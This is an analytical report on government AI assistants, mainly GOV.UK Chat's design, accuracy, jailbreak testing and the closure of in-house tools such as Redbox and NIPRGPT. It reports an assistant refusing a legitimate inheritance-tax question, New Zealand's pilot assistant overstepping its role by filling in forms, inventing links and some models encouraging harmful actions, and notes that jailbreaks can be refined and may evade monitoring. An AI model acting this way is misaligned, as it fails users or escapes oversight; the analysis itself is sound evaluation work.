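Software prepares GOV.UK's pages for search before the parent types anything. The site has more than 700,000 pages. According to the October 2025 transparency record from DSIT, the department that includes GDS, the software filters out documents that probably contain personal data or don't suit a chatbot, which leaves about 100,000 pages. It then splits these at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages. Each passage keeps the headings above it, so a paragraph that begins "You can apply if" is still stored with the name of the benefit. When a department changes a page, the publishing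 system sends the new text to the search index.

The system first checks the parent's question for a phone number, email address or card number by matching patterns. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the parent. Claude then classifies the question, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or something the guidance can answer, and picks a way of responding from a fixed set. One option is to ask the parent what they meant. The team added this after the web pilot, in which some people got no answer because of how they had phrased a question. A separate guardrail blocks inappropriate questions before Claude writes an answer.

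For an ordinary question, the search retrieves and ranks passages, and Claude writes an answer from them, citing the pages it used. If the guidance covers only part of the question, GDS has Claude give a partial answer and point to the nearest guidance. Another language model then checks the draft for tone, quality and anything that amounts to advice. The parent sees the draft only if it passes, with links to the source pages and a reminder to check them.

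All this takes an average of 10.7 seconds, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Users were more satisfied when the team simulated faster answers. The team could display the start of an answer while Claude is still writing the rest, as public chatbots do. But a check on the finished draft can't block words already on the screen, and the team says it would have to redesign some of its guardrails first.

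The Claude models run on Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service. When a reader of the GDS blog asked why the team hadn't hosted an open model itself, Sam Dub, the lead product manager, replied that the team had tested several models, including open ones, and had chosen the most accurate that was still fast enough. He gave no scores, so it is unclear how far behind the open models were. He also said that the team keeps the choice under review and uses smaller models wherever it can in the rest of the system.

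### What 90% accuracy means

GDS ran the first pilot on the web, starting in November 2024, and the second in the GOV.UK phone app in October 2025.

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed for quality | 1,084 | 1,338 |
| Survey responses analysed | 576 | 45 |

The main result is a rise in accuracy from 76%, the team's earliest benchmark, to 90%. The starting point is uncertain, because Lord Vallance, a minister, told the House of Lords in 2024 that answers in the first user test were accurate 80% of the time (Parallel Parliament reproduces his reply). The two figures may come from different tests or different ways of marking. GDS credits the improvement to both its data scientists and better models from the supplier, but doesn't separate their effects, so it is unclear how much the assistant's limits and documents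 contributed.

Subject experts and automated tools assess the answers, and an answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published guidance. Many of the inaccurate answers were right about one part of a question but did not address another. GDS does not say how many were simply false.

Accuracy also has to be read together with the answer rate. GOV.UK Chat answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to the questions it answered, then

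0.88 × 0.90 = 0.792,

so about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer, 9% get an inaccurate one and 12% get none. (The 90% can hardly be the share of all in-scope questions that got an accurate answer, since the assistant answered only 88% of them.) At the same rates, the council's 40,000 housing questions a year would produce about 31,700 accurate answers, 3,500 inaccurate ones and 4,800 refusals. The refusals are a nuisance if they come with the housing office's phone number. The 3,500 inaccurate answers are the greater risk, because the residents who receive them have no particular reason to ring anyone.

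Chance has little effect on these figures. If the 90% comes from the app pilot's 1,338 reviewed questions, its margin of error is less than two percentage points. The satisfaction figures are much less certain. GDS reports that 73% of app users found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied with it, which matches 33 and 29 of the 45 people in the app survey. With so few responses, the margin of error is 13 or 14 points, and those who replied may not resemble the other 600.

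Users said GOV.UK Chat saved them time, and some said it had saved them a phone call. DSIT's record, which draws on the earlier research, describes the assistant as faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK but only "comparable to using GOV.UK Search". The time-saving claim therefore also needs caution, because a good search box may work almost as well for a simple question.

### Three tax questions and a childcare limit

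Outside testers have asked far fewer questions, but they have published their questions and what went wrong. After the launch, Ruby Flanagan, a writer at the consumer organisation Which?, tested GOV.UK Chat on three tax subjects that Which? readers often raise.

Flanagan first asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. The assistant refused, and rephrasing the question didn't help. Her third attempt produced a message that the response did not meet its content guidelines, which suggests that Claude had written a draft and the final check had blocked it. The assistant might have helped by explaining the inheritance tax rules without recommending anything. The 88% answer rate may also leave out refusals like this one. If the team classes Flanagan's question as a request for advice, it may count as out of scope rather than unanswered, even though most people would think of inheritance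 tax as a government subject.

On rental income, the assistant gave the tax-free allowance, the reporting limits and the registration deadline. It left out that a landlord must choose between the allowance and deducting actual expenses, that mortgage interest isn't a simple deductible expense, and that new digital reporting rules apply to landlords and self-employed people who earn more than £50,000. When Flanagan asked about the digital rules by name, which a landlord who had never heard of them wouldn't think to do, she got a detailed answer with dates and thresholds. The information was therefore in the assistant's documents, but either the search hadn't retrieved it or the model hadn't used it in the first answer.

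LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports a more serious error, found by the tax expert Dan Neidle. He asked whether a £1,000 rise on a £99,000 salary would affect his tax-free childcare. The assistant told him that the scheme has no upper income limit, but it has one at £100,000. A parent who believed this could accept a slightly larger rise and lose the benefit. Neidle also asked about selling two MacBooks on eBay for £1,300, and the assistant brought up capital gains tax, which doesn't apply to the laptops.

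Neither tester asked enough questions to establish a failure rate, and Neidle may have picked ones he expected to cause trouble, as a good tester should. But their tests show that a single accuracy figure doesn't reflect how serious the errors are. An answer that omits a minor detail and an answer that denies the existence of an income limit each count as one inaccurate answer, although only the second is likely to cost a family a lot of money. The council should record the probable cost of each error as well as the number of errors.

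Ian Murray, the minister responsible, told *The Times* that the assistant was much more accurate than humans. That may be true, since call-centre staff also make mistakes, but the research methods GDS lists for its pilots don't include asking human advisers the same questions, so they don't support the comparison.

### Why 508 blocked attempts are weak evidence of security

Users in the two pilots tried 508 times to jailbreak GOV.UK Chat, that is, to trick it into giving an inappropriate or harmful reply. GDS reports that the chatbot's guardrails stopped every attempt.

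By the rule of three, 508 attempted attacks without a success would put the attack success rate below about 0.6%, but only if future attempts resemble past ones. Many people who tried in a pilot probably did so out of curiosity and gave up after a message or two, whereas a determined attacker can study the refusals, adjust the wording and post whatever works for others to copy.

The count may be incomplete, because the team can record a successful jailbreak only if a person or software detects it, and a message that gets past the guardrails may also get past the monitoring. GDS doesn't explain how it identified the 508.

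According to DSIT's record, specialists from the AI Security Institute and a separate security assessment found GOV.UK Chat resilient overall, but both found that nobody can guarantee that every jailbreak attempt will fail. The assistant cannot access tax accounts or submit forms, so a successful jailbreak would produce little beyond embarrassing or misleading text.

### Is it more accurate than a public chatbot?

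In the same account of the pilots, GDS claims that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. This is the comparison that matters most to an organisation choosing between a purpose-built assistant and a general chatbot, but others cannot check it because GDS has not published the names of the assistants, their scores, the questions or the date. DSIT's record describes GOV.UK Chat as "beating industry standards" without naming the standards, and confirms that the test questions are not public.

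Which?'s *Can you trust AI* reports on a separate test of consumer assistants, in which Gemini scored 69%, Microsoft's Copilot 68%, ChatGPT 64% and Meta AI 55%, according to TechRound. One question deliberately gave the annual allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts, as £25,000 instead of £20,000, and neither ChatGPT nor Copilot corrected the mistake. These scores are not directly comparable with GOV.UK Chat's 90%, because the questions and the marking were different. When Which? tried GOV.UK Chat, it did not put the same three tax subjects to a consumer assistant.

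The claim is still plausible, because GOV.UK Chat searches a filtered set of official pages, while a public chatbot may pick up an old newspaper article or a page that sells a service. It can also be tested unusually cleanly, because GOV.UK Chat runs on the same language model as Claude, Anthropic's public chatbot, according to *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the government's guide for users. GDS could give both assistants the same questions, let the public Claude search the web, and ask experts to mark the answers without knowing which assistant wrote them. If the model versions matched, any difference would come from the documents, instructions and checks. The experts would need a neutral standard, because an answer from Claude could be correct and still fail to meet GOV.UK's rules for published content.

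### The same question on different days

The most relevant independent evidence on public chatbots comes from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) reports the first results of a benchmark in which staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They marked the answers to 22 questions by hand for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on questions that matter to democracy. Some of the 22 questions were about simple facts, and others were about disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

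Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind any of the sensitive questions. But chatbots presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different ones. How clearly they attributed claims to sources varied. A few answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

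Asking the same 22 questions daily for ten weeks gives about 70 answers per question from each chatbot, which is a good test of consistency but covers a narrow range of questions. GOV.UK Chat's pilots tested breadth better because they covered thousands of questions from real users. GDS lists consistent answers among its criteria, but its published pilot results include no figure for consistency.

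Two assistants can both be 90% accurate and fail in different ways. Suppose one always gets the same tenth of questions wrong, and the other gets every question wrong on one day in ten. Residents who ask the first assistant one of those questions twice will get the same wrong answer, but the council can find the error by testing that question once, and then fix it. The second assistant will usually pass such a test, so its errors are harder to find, and two neighbours with the same problem may receive different advice.

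A purpose-built assistant should be less prone to some of these faults. GOV.UK Chat's index changes whenever a department updates a page, which ought to reduce outdated answers as long as the department keeps its guidance current. A council's housing assistant serves a single district, so its instructions can state which nation's rules apply, whereas a public chatbot has to infer this or ask. Models without a document search can also get it wrong. According to the Open Data Institute (ODI), one of the open models in the CitizenQuery tests described earlier told a pregnant woman that a maternity grant was available in Scotland when it wasn't. Limiting an assistant's documents does less to make its answers consistent, because the model can still word its answer differently each time and leave out a different exception.

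### New Zealand's pilot

The team behind Govt.nz, New Zealand's government website, tested a similar design and described its faults more fully than its successes. The team tried seven language models, then tested Gemini and Claude Sonnet extensively in an assistant that answered only from a selection of government websites. 85% of participants said the assistant was a more efficient way to find government information than their previous methods.

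The account doesn't give an accuracy rate or the number of participants behind the 85%. Its descriptions of errors are more useful. The assistant sometimes invented links, gave wrong answers with too much certainty, and picked outdated pages over better ones because nobody had told it which sources to prefer. GDS dealt with two of these problems by ranking documents and making the model cite the pages it had received. The New Zealand assistant also went beyond its job by trying to fill in forms or work out whether users were eligible for a service, which confused people and duplicated tools the agencies already had.

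Better instructions improved the models' performance by between 77% and 115%, but without a description of the measure, it is hard to know what improved. The choice of model also matters, because when testers sent violent and aggressive messages, some models kept an appropriate tone and others replied inappropriately, even encouraging harmful actions. Restricting an assistant to a set of documents does not assure an operator of how the model will respond to messages those documents don't cover.

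The pilot unexpectedly helped the people who write the guidance, because the assistant revealed duplicate, outdated and contradictory pages. The council would probably find similar problems. If two of its pages contradict each other about who repairs a boiler, correcting them helps every resident, including those who never use the assistant.

### Whether users notice the mistakes

Both governments rely on users to check answers, so an error rate means little unless we know how many errors they catch. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some people in early tests believed the assistant's answers couldn't be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK, while others thought they would be able to spot a mistake. After the team added introductory messages about AI errors, just under 80% of research participants understood that an answer could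 be inaccurate.

About one person in five still did not understand the warnings after the team had worked on them. A trusted name is an advantage for a first-party assistant, but it is also a hazard because people may check a government's answer less carefully than one from ChatGPT. In the app, the team has cut the introduction to three short screens, one of which tells users that AI can make mistakes. The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) explains the change but gives no new figure for how many people understand the warning. It also reports that users found the assistant more capable than they had expected a government chatbot to be, which may make them trust it even more.

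In New Zealand, showing sources and admitting uncertainty increased users' trust, even when answers were imperfect. Whether this added trust is good depends on what people do with the source links. An operator could record how often users open them and, in a research session, plant an error in an answer to see who finds it. The published results from the two governments include no such test.

### Use since the launch

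The Government Digital Service (GDS) made GOV.UK Chat available to app users without publicity on 26 March 2026 and announced it on 14 May. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, and performance stayed at the level of the recent pilot, according to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Hargrove, 2026). Hargrove, the GDS deputy director responsible for the project, gives no new accuracy or answer rate. In July, GDS's *GOV.UK app* (2026) reported over 600,000 downloads of the app but said only that "thousands of people" were using the assistant.

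*AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users in the week of the announcement. A little over 1% of them had therefore tried the assistant by then. These users aren't a cross-section of the public. Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access* reports that the app needs a fairly recent phone or tablet, and that Android users who navigate with an external keyboard could not select individual links in the assistant's answers, which the government relies on for checking. The app pilot was narrower still, because everyone in it used Apple's system for trying out unreleased apps. People with an old phone, a disability or little experience of AI may phrase questions differently and get worse answers, and the pilot's 90% figure can't rule this out.

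Ministers also hope to relieve call centres. The government's launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, cites research suggesting that GOV.UK Chat could answer up to half of callers' questions. During the quiet launch it received about 300 questions a day, while the tax authority alone takes around 100,000 calls a day. Even with far more users, GDS couldn't tell from the number of questions answered how many calls the assistant had prevented, because some people will ask it about things they would otherwise have looked up, and some will ring after getting a confusing answer. GDS would have to compare later calls from similar people with and without access. It would also have to follow some of them for longer to learn whether they claimed the right benefit or paid the right tax.

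An outside body could do some of this work. In the House of Lords answer cited earlier, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd also referred to "independent evaluation" of the assistant, but she did not name an independent evaluator of its accuracy. A council that built its own assistant could set a better example at little cost by publishing a few hundred test questions with the answers and marks, and keeping another set private for later tests.

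GDS is experimenting with versions of GOV.UK Chat that carry out simple transactions or pass a user to a department's staff. The pilot figures cover only written answers, so they don't show how reliably such a version would submit a claim.

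## Organisations that built their own assistant, and some that gave it up

GOV.UK Chat is still expanding, but governments have closed several other assistants they had built, some within two years. Most of these were tools for staff. Their histories help show which reasons for building an assistant still hold once a supplier sells something similar.

### Redbox and the department that kept its copy

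The most useful comparison is between two British government teams that began with the same code. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a unit of engineers in central government, built Redbox to help civil servants summarise documents and prepare briefings. It published the code, and the Department for Business and Trade set up its own copy in 2024. i.AI retired its code in December 2025, but the department kept its version and renamed it DBT Assist.

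The Department for Business and Trade wanted a tool for confidential papers. Its transparency record, *DBT*, says that before Redbox its staff had no language-model product that could take material marked Official Sensitive. They could use public chatbots, but not with classified information. i.AI's code was free and already mature, and Laing (2024), in *How generative AI is accelerating outcomes in DBT*, reports that the department had it running in a month. Redbox uses a rented model, as GOV.UK Chat does. At the time of the record, the model was Claude 3 Sonnet, running on Amazon's hosting service.

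The first trial lasted three months and involved fifteen people. By February 2025, about 200 people had access and around 50 used the tool on a given day. A dedicated product team maintained and developed it daily. That is a lot of staff for 200 users, although any trial looks expensive per user.

Laing supports the early claims of benefit with comments from users. One policy adviser on company law had expected Redbox to identify labour market changes as a theme. It didn't, but it found several others that the adviser accepted as valid and saw as a useful correction of professional bias. A newcomer to the subject, though, would not have known that a theme was missing.

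i.AI's own Redbox had many more users. Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025), which summarises a report in the *Financial Times*, puts the number of civil servants with access over the year at more than 3,100. About 2,000 were still using it monthly by April 2025. A tool that keeps nearly two thirds of its potential users is doing fairly well, so lack of interest probably doesn't explain the closure.

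Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, gave a different explanation for i.AI's closure of Redbox and other pilots. According to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026), he wrote to a parliamentary committee that the pilots had shown that AI could make offices more efficient, but that several were "now superseded by more modern, widely available platforms". He also wanted to move the engineers to problems in areas such as social housing and education.

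By then the department's version had become a different product. Dennen and Chernbumroong explain that the old name had begun to mislead users, who expected the central government tool. Features for specific tasks had replaced the blank chat box. They include a Submissions Checker, which looks for weak arguments and evidence in papers for ministers, and InvestLens, which finds information about companies in the department's internal databases. In February 2026 the team was also working on a planner for trade negotiations that would draw on precedents.

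Some of these features are easier to replace than others. An official could get some of the Submissions Checker's help by pasting a page of good instructions into any approved chatbot. InvestLens needs databases that an outside product can't access until someone connects it to them. Dennen and Chernbumroong quote a policy adviser who found the checker impressive and thought it prevented ministers' offices from returning documents for correction, but they don't say how many documents were returned before and after it was introduced.

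The two teams started with the same code, but i.AI had to justify Redbox as a product for the whole of government, while the department needed only to satisfy its own staff. That difference in scope may have mattered less than having a team close to the users and a budget to continue. The Department for Business and Trade's evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), appeared 18 months after the trial ended, too late to help another department decide whether to keep its copy of i.AI's code.

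The department has since built a second assistant, Ask DBT, which answers staff questions using only the intranet. Revell (2026) reports in *Introducing Ask DBT* that support teams kept receiving the same questions about IT equipment, travel and expenses. Off-the-shelf tools were available, but they had licence fees and were harder to adapt. The data scientists and service engineers also took time to understand each other's requirements, which a comparison of licence fees would not include.

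More than 30% of the people with access to Ask DBT during its trial used it. Revell reports that the assistant answered 61% of queries immediately, though this figure doesn't measure whether the answers were correct. It suggests that about four in ten queries got no immediate answer, even though the tool was built for routine questions. In those cases, the assistant pointed users to source material.

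### A chatbot that the US Air Force meant to replace

NIPRGPT was a much larger project than Redbox and ended similarly. The US Air Force's research laboratory launched it in June 2024 on the military's unclassified network, which it is named after. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, leaders wanted to give troops an approved tool so that they would not put sensitive data into unauthorised ones.

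The Air Force Research Laboratory never presented NIPRGPT as permanent. In its launch announcement, *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT*, the laboratory called the system "an experimental bridge" and said it would keep looking at industry's products as they matured. The closure therefore doesn't show that the project failed, though it came earlier and faster than users had expected.

NIPRGPT was a general chatbot that staff could ask about almost any part of their work, with limits on the data they could enter. They could also upload documents for it to search. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) states that the system was cleared for controlled unclassified information, which isn't secret but still needs protection. It prohibits classified and export-controlled material, health records and anything that identifies a person. An officer could use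 the chatbot to draft a training plan but not to summarise a named recruit's file. The system logged every interaction, and users had to accept that the government might monitor them.

More than 80,000 people tried NIPRGPT in its first three months, and over 700,000 had used it by the time it closed. These are cumulative totals, so they don't show how many people came back. Redbox's figure of 2,000 monthly users is far smaller but is better evidence of regular use.

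Within the Pentagon, the Army and the Air Force disagreed about whether NIPRGPT was safe. The Army blocked it from its networks in April 2025 because of concerns about cybersecurity and data governance. Three months later, the Air Force published its FAQ, which cited independent security assessments and extensive tests by a certified team of attackers. The Army had also developed a competing assistant, CamoGPT, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* reports. Two parts of the same department had therefore paid for similar tools.

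On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial assistants to its entire workforce. The first was a government version of Google's Gemini. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that this version had the same security level as NIPRGPT, and that the Pentagon later added ChatGPT and Grok. Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, wrote that his service was adopting GenAI.mil and phasing out older AI systems, partly to simplify what it ran (quoted in ExecutiveGov).

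The models may have changed very little. The Air Force never disclosed which ones NIPRGPT used, but they reportedly included versions of Gemini and Claude. NIPRGPT had offered permission to use such models with protected information. Once Google's own product had that permission, the Air Force had much less reason to maintain a separate interface. Similarly, DBT's first reason for adopting Redbox would no longer apply once any supplier got approval for Official Sensitive papers.

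The closure was hard on people who had built their work around the tool. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reports that users had three weeks to move, although the platform was originally due to close in 2026. They would lose their chat histories and workspaces, and their uploaded files would not transfer automatically. The Air Force had not provided an export tool, and it conceded in a memo to staff that GenAI.mil might not meet every specific need.

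An organisation that owns its assistant can avoid this because it sets the closing date and controls the stored files. It can give users several months' notice and a button to download their work. The Air Force had that power but used little of it, which shows that control belongs to the operator and not to the staff who depend on the tool.

### Berlin and Canada

Berlin launched BärGPT in the same month that the Air Force and i.AI abandoned their tools. Critics asked why the city had built an assistant when other German states already had them. Hinterding replies that his team examined those products in the spring of 2025 and tried them with Berlin's employees, who consistently gave negative feedback. Some products were worse than the team's own prototypes. Others were unfinished, proprietary or too expensive for Berlin, and adopting one could take months or years.

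He also feared that Berlin would become "a second-class user", because the state that owned the software would decide what to develop next and Berlin's requirements would have to wait. DBT avoided this by taking Redbox's code and developing it independently. Its experience suggests that a city can reuse software without accepting the original owner's priorities, as long as the code is open and the city has developers to maintain a separate version.

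Hinterding accepts that a prototype such as BärGPT may disappear because another solution works better. He compares assistants with browsers and operating systems, where competition improves the products. The comparison favours his side a little, because taxpayers don't usually fund several competing browsers. He also argues for specialised products over general chatbots, yet BärGPT is meant for daily use by tens of thousands of employees, who presumably need help with very different tasks.

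Canada's reason for building CANChat, to keep it under Canadian law alone, may last longer. A foreign supplier can obtain a security clearance and add features, but it can't easily stop being subject to its own country's law. A Canadian company's commercial product could still replace CANChat if it too was subject only to Canadian law. In June 2026 some departments already had CANChat, and the government planned to extend it to the whole federal service in phases from July.

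### The case against building

In Nextgov's *AI.gov*, Nicolas Chaillan, former chief software officer of the US Air Force, argues against building assistants in-house. He objects to a plan by the General Services Administration, which runs shared services for the US government, to build a chatbot and a connection to several companies' models. Chaillan argues that federal purchasing rules require agencies to prefer commercial products, and that government software usually arrives late with half the features. He adds that a product with thousands of customers improves faster than one used only by its owner.

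Chaillan founded Ask Sage, which sells an AI platform to government, so he would gain if agencies took his advice. He gives no figures to support his claim that building often costs more. He also overstates how much these projects duplicate, because the proposed system would have used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the government was building only the interface, the connections and the usage reports. He suggests that agencies instead work with suppliers on specialised agents for jobs such as fraud detection and contract analysis. DBT made a similar choice when it replaced its blank chat box, apart from who does the work.

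People with nothing to sell also complain about duplication. Capacity's *Think tank criticises UK civil service AI fund* reports a think tank's call for the government to "stop spending money on reinventing the wheel". The think tank wanted departments to have standing budgets for mixed teams that could build what worked and expand it, so it was not against in-house development. DBT had to rename "Assist" to "DBT Assist" to avoid confusion with two other government tools, GCS Assist and Survey Assist, which suggests there are many similar projects.

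A shortage of staff may be a greater obstacle than either of these. i.AI began with 30 people and planned to more than double. *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT* (Trendall, 2024) reports that it had passed 40 by September 2024, a little over 60% of its target. According to Fudzilla, it had 46 of the 70 staff ministers had promised at the start of June 2025, so it had gained at most five people in nine months. It spent £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025.

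In reply to a freedom of information request, DSIT, the department responsible for i.AI, attributed the underspending mainly to recruitment delays. It later said that it did not recognise claims about hiring problems and that finding the best people takes time. Pay is a more likely cause than a lack of applicants, since nearly 250 people had reportedly applied for recently advertised posts. The unit's average salary was £67,300, almost twice the civil service median, but software engineers at OpenAI started on about $238,000. Several former members of i.AI have since moved to AI companies.

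If a national unit with unspent money couldn't fill its posts, a council will struggle to hire even two or three developers. It may then lose the only one who understands the system. Copying open code makes an assistant easier to build but not to maintain. When i.AI retired Redbox, every department with a copy had to maintain it alone or move to something else.

The cost of a staff assistant depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose it costs *C* to build and *m* a year to maintain, and would replace a commercial product at *L* per person per year for *n* people. Building is cheaper only if the assistant survives for *T* years, where

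*C* + *mT* < *nLT*, so *T* > *C*/(*nL* − *m*),

provided that the licences would cost more each year than the maintenance. If the council spent £60,000 on a writing assistant for 200 officers and £20,000 a year on maintenance, and the alternative cost £200 per officer, then *T* would have to be more than three years. NIPRGPT lasted 18 months.

Real values for *C* are hard to find. If i.AI had spent its entire £5 million on Redbox, the cost would have been £2,500 per monthly user. The true figure must be lower because the unit built many other tools, but its total spending doesn't show how much lower.

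Sometimes *L* is close to zero. KNKX's *Mayor Wilson pumps the brakes on Seattle AI chatbot adoption* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot is included at no extra cost in the office software that Seattle, like most local governments, already uses. Such a council can't save money by building a general assistant, though it might gain other benefits. A housing assistant for residents doesn't save licence fees either, since residents can use a public chatbot for free, so the council has to justify it by better answers or fewer calls.

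Buying an assistant doesn't guarantee results, so an organisation that requires proof of productivity from its own assistant should also require it from one it buys. The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) also tried Copilot, with 1,000 licences, from October to December 2024. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that the evaluation found time savings for most users, especially on written work, but no evidence that these had led to higher productivity. People who used Copilot to schedule meetings or generate images took longer than they would have without it. DBT concluded that it needed a further evaluation to judge value for money.

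The rollout of a purchased assistant can also stall for political reasons. Seattle had tested Copilot with 500 employees, and the 185 who answered a survey reported saving an average of two and a half hours a week. The city planned to offer it to all staff from late February 2026. Katie Wilson, who became mayor in January, paused the expansion so that her administration could settle its own priorities for AI. The 500 testers kept their access.

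### Staff who use public chatbots anyway

Supporters and opponents of in-house tools both cite the risk of shadow AI, which is staff using unapproved chatbots. The Air Force built NIPRGPT partly to prevent this. Chaillan argues that in-house tools encourage it, because employees given a poor product will look for a better one elsewhere. Both can be right, because an approved tool reduces the temptation only if it does the jobs staff would otherwise take to a public chatbot.

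Seattle city employees were not authorised to use ChatGPT, but some experimented with it, according to chat logs that KNKX obtained through public records requests. They used it mainly to draft emails, presentations and grant applications. One employee asked for help making a request for state funding more persuasive.

These logs prove that unapproved use happened in one city, but they can't show how common it was. They predate the planned expansion of Copilot, so they also can't show whether employees would have switched once they had an approved alternative. The city could test this by comparing traffic to public chatbots from offices with and without Copilot, though this would miss chatbot use on personal phones.

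Narrow assistants can't do some of the tasks in the logs, such as helping an employee with a grant application or an officer with a committee presentation, if they answer only from the intranet or only about housing. A council that offers its staff nothing else may therefore not help with the tasks for which they most often use ChatGPT. It could provide an approved commercial chatbot for general writing and keep its few developers for work that needs the council's own systems.

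### Whether task-specific tools last longer

Redbox and NIPRGPT suggest that a general chat tool is easily replaced, while DBT Assist suggests that a tool tied to an organisation's data and working methods may last longer. A plausible reason is that suppliers compete to improve general writing and summarising for millions of customers but have little reason to build a tool for British trade negotiators.

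Justice Transcribe, another British tool, seems to fit the pattern. The Ministry of Justice and the prison and probation service developed it to write notes of probation officers' meetings, and gave it to all officers between February and March 2026. Staff report better notes and more attention to the person in front of them, according to the National Audit Office's *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities*. The ministry and the probation service estimate that the tool will save 450,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of 270 full-time employees, but this is the developers' own forecast and not an independent measurement.

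The other British closures fit the pattern less well. Murray also announced in the letter the closure of three tools for specific tasks, and the government kept two others.

| Tool | Purpose | Latest published status |
|---|---|---|
| Redbox (i.AI) | General summarising and briefing | Closed, December 2025 |
| NIPRGPT | General chat for the US military | Closed, December 2025 |
| BärGPT | General assistant for Berlin's administration | Launched, December 2025 |
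| CANChat | General chat for Canadian public servants | Expanding, June 2026 |
| Parlex | Searching parliamentary debates | Closed, 2026 |
| Caddy | Helping advisers at Citizens Advice | Closed, 2026 |
| Medguard | Supporting pharmacists | Closed, 2026 |
| Extract | Digitising old planning documents | In development, 2026 |
| Consult | Analysing consultation responses | In development, 2026 |
| DBT Assist | Checking submissions, finding company information | In use, February 2026 |
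| Ask DBT | Answering questions from the intranet | In use, June 2026 |
| Justice Transcribe | Writing notes of probation meetings | In use, 2026 |

Two of the four general tools have closed, compared with three of the eight specific ones. The difference is far too small to support a rule. If the five closures had fallen at random among the 12 tools, at least two of the four general ones would have closed 58% of the time. The result also depends on how one classifies DBT Assist, which began as a general chat. If it counts as general, two of five general tools have closed and three of seven specific ones, which makes the closure rate slightly higher for specific tools.

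A narrow purpose may matter less than access to information that outsiders lack. Parlex had a very specific job, but it searched debates that anyone can read, so a general chatbot with a good search tool might do the same work. InvestLens, Ask DBT and Justice Transcribe depend on internal databases, an intranet and confidential meetings. All three have survived so far, but Redbox also looked successful in its first year, and none of the three has been in general use long enough to test the idea.

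Suppliers are also working to offer that advantage. Copilot already works in Outlook, Teams, Word and Excel, which hold much of an organisation's internal information. Revell's own account shows that off-the-shelf products could have searched DBT's intranet at a price. If a commercial assistant can connect to the same documents with the same permissions, the in-house version has to be more accurate, cheaper or better suited to the organisation.

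Tying an assistant closely to one organisation carries a risk, because the organisation may change. In July 2026 the government replaced DBT with a new department that also covers innovation and science. If the new department merges its intranets and databases, developers will have to adapt Ask DBT and InvestLens to different material, whereas the merger would barely affect a general chatbot.

The council's housing assistant depends on local policies that no supplier has much reason to maintain, so on this reasoning it is more likely to last than a general writing assistant for council staff. The council should still compare it with a current commercial assistant every year. If the commercial one does as well for less money, the council can close its own and keep the corrected documents and test questions, which it would need for any replacement.

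## What happens when the supplier changes, suspends or withdraws a model

The council can decide when to close its housing assistant, but if it rents the underlying model, the supplier decides how long that model stays available. In 2026 suppliers retired several models, suspended a new one within hours and gave notice to a large customer, while the US government told its agencies to stop using one supplier. Organisations often build their own assistants to be independent of suppliers, but these events show that renting the model limits that independence.

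### Who holds the controls

The council can send people to a public chatbot or run its own assistant, using either a rented model or one it hosts. To host one, it would download a model with openly available weights and run it on machines it controls. With a rented model, the council's software sends each question to the supplier through an application programming interface (API), the connection that developers' programs use.

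| Task | Public chatbot | Own assistant, rented model | Own assistant, self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the model version | The supplier | The council, until the supplier retires that version | The council |
| Return to an earlier version | The supplier | The council, while the supplier still offers it | The council, if it kept a copy |
| Inspect the logs | The supplier | The council, except inside the supplier's service | The council |
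| Switch the service off | The supplier | The council or the supplier | The council |

A supplier can withdraw a model from its chatbot but keep offering it through its API. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT and from its work and coding products but left API access unchanged, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Staff who relied on GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT had to get used to another model, while an organisation whose own assistant called it through the API could carry on as before.

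OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out, then brought it back after some paying users said they needed more time. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently retire the model from ChatGPT 15 days later. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could keep using it in their custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular job) until 3 April. The API versions are due to shut down on 14 January 2027, eleven months after most ChatGPT users lost the model. Users of a public chatbot can sometimes get an old version back by complaining, but they can't restore it themselves.

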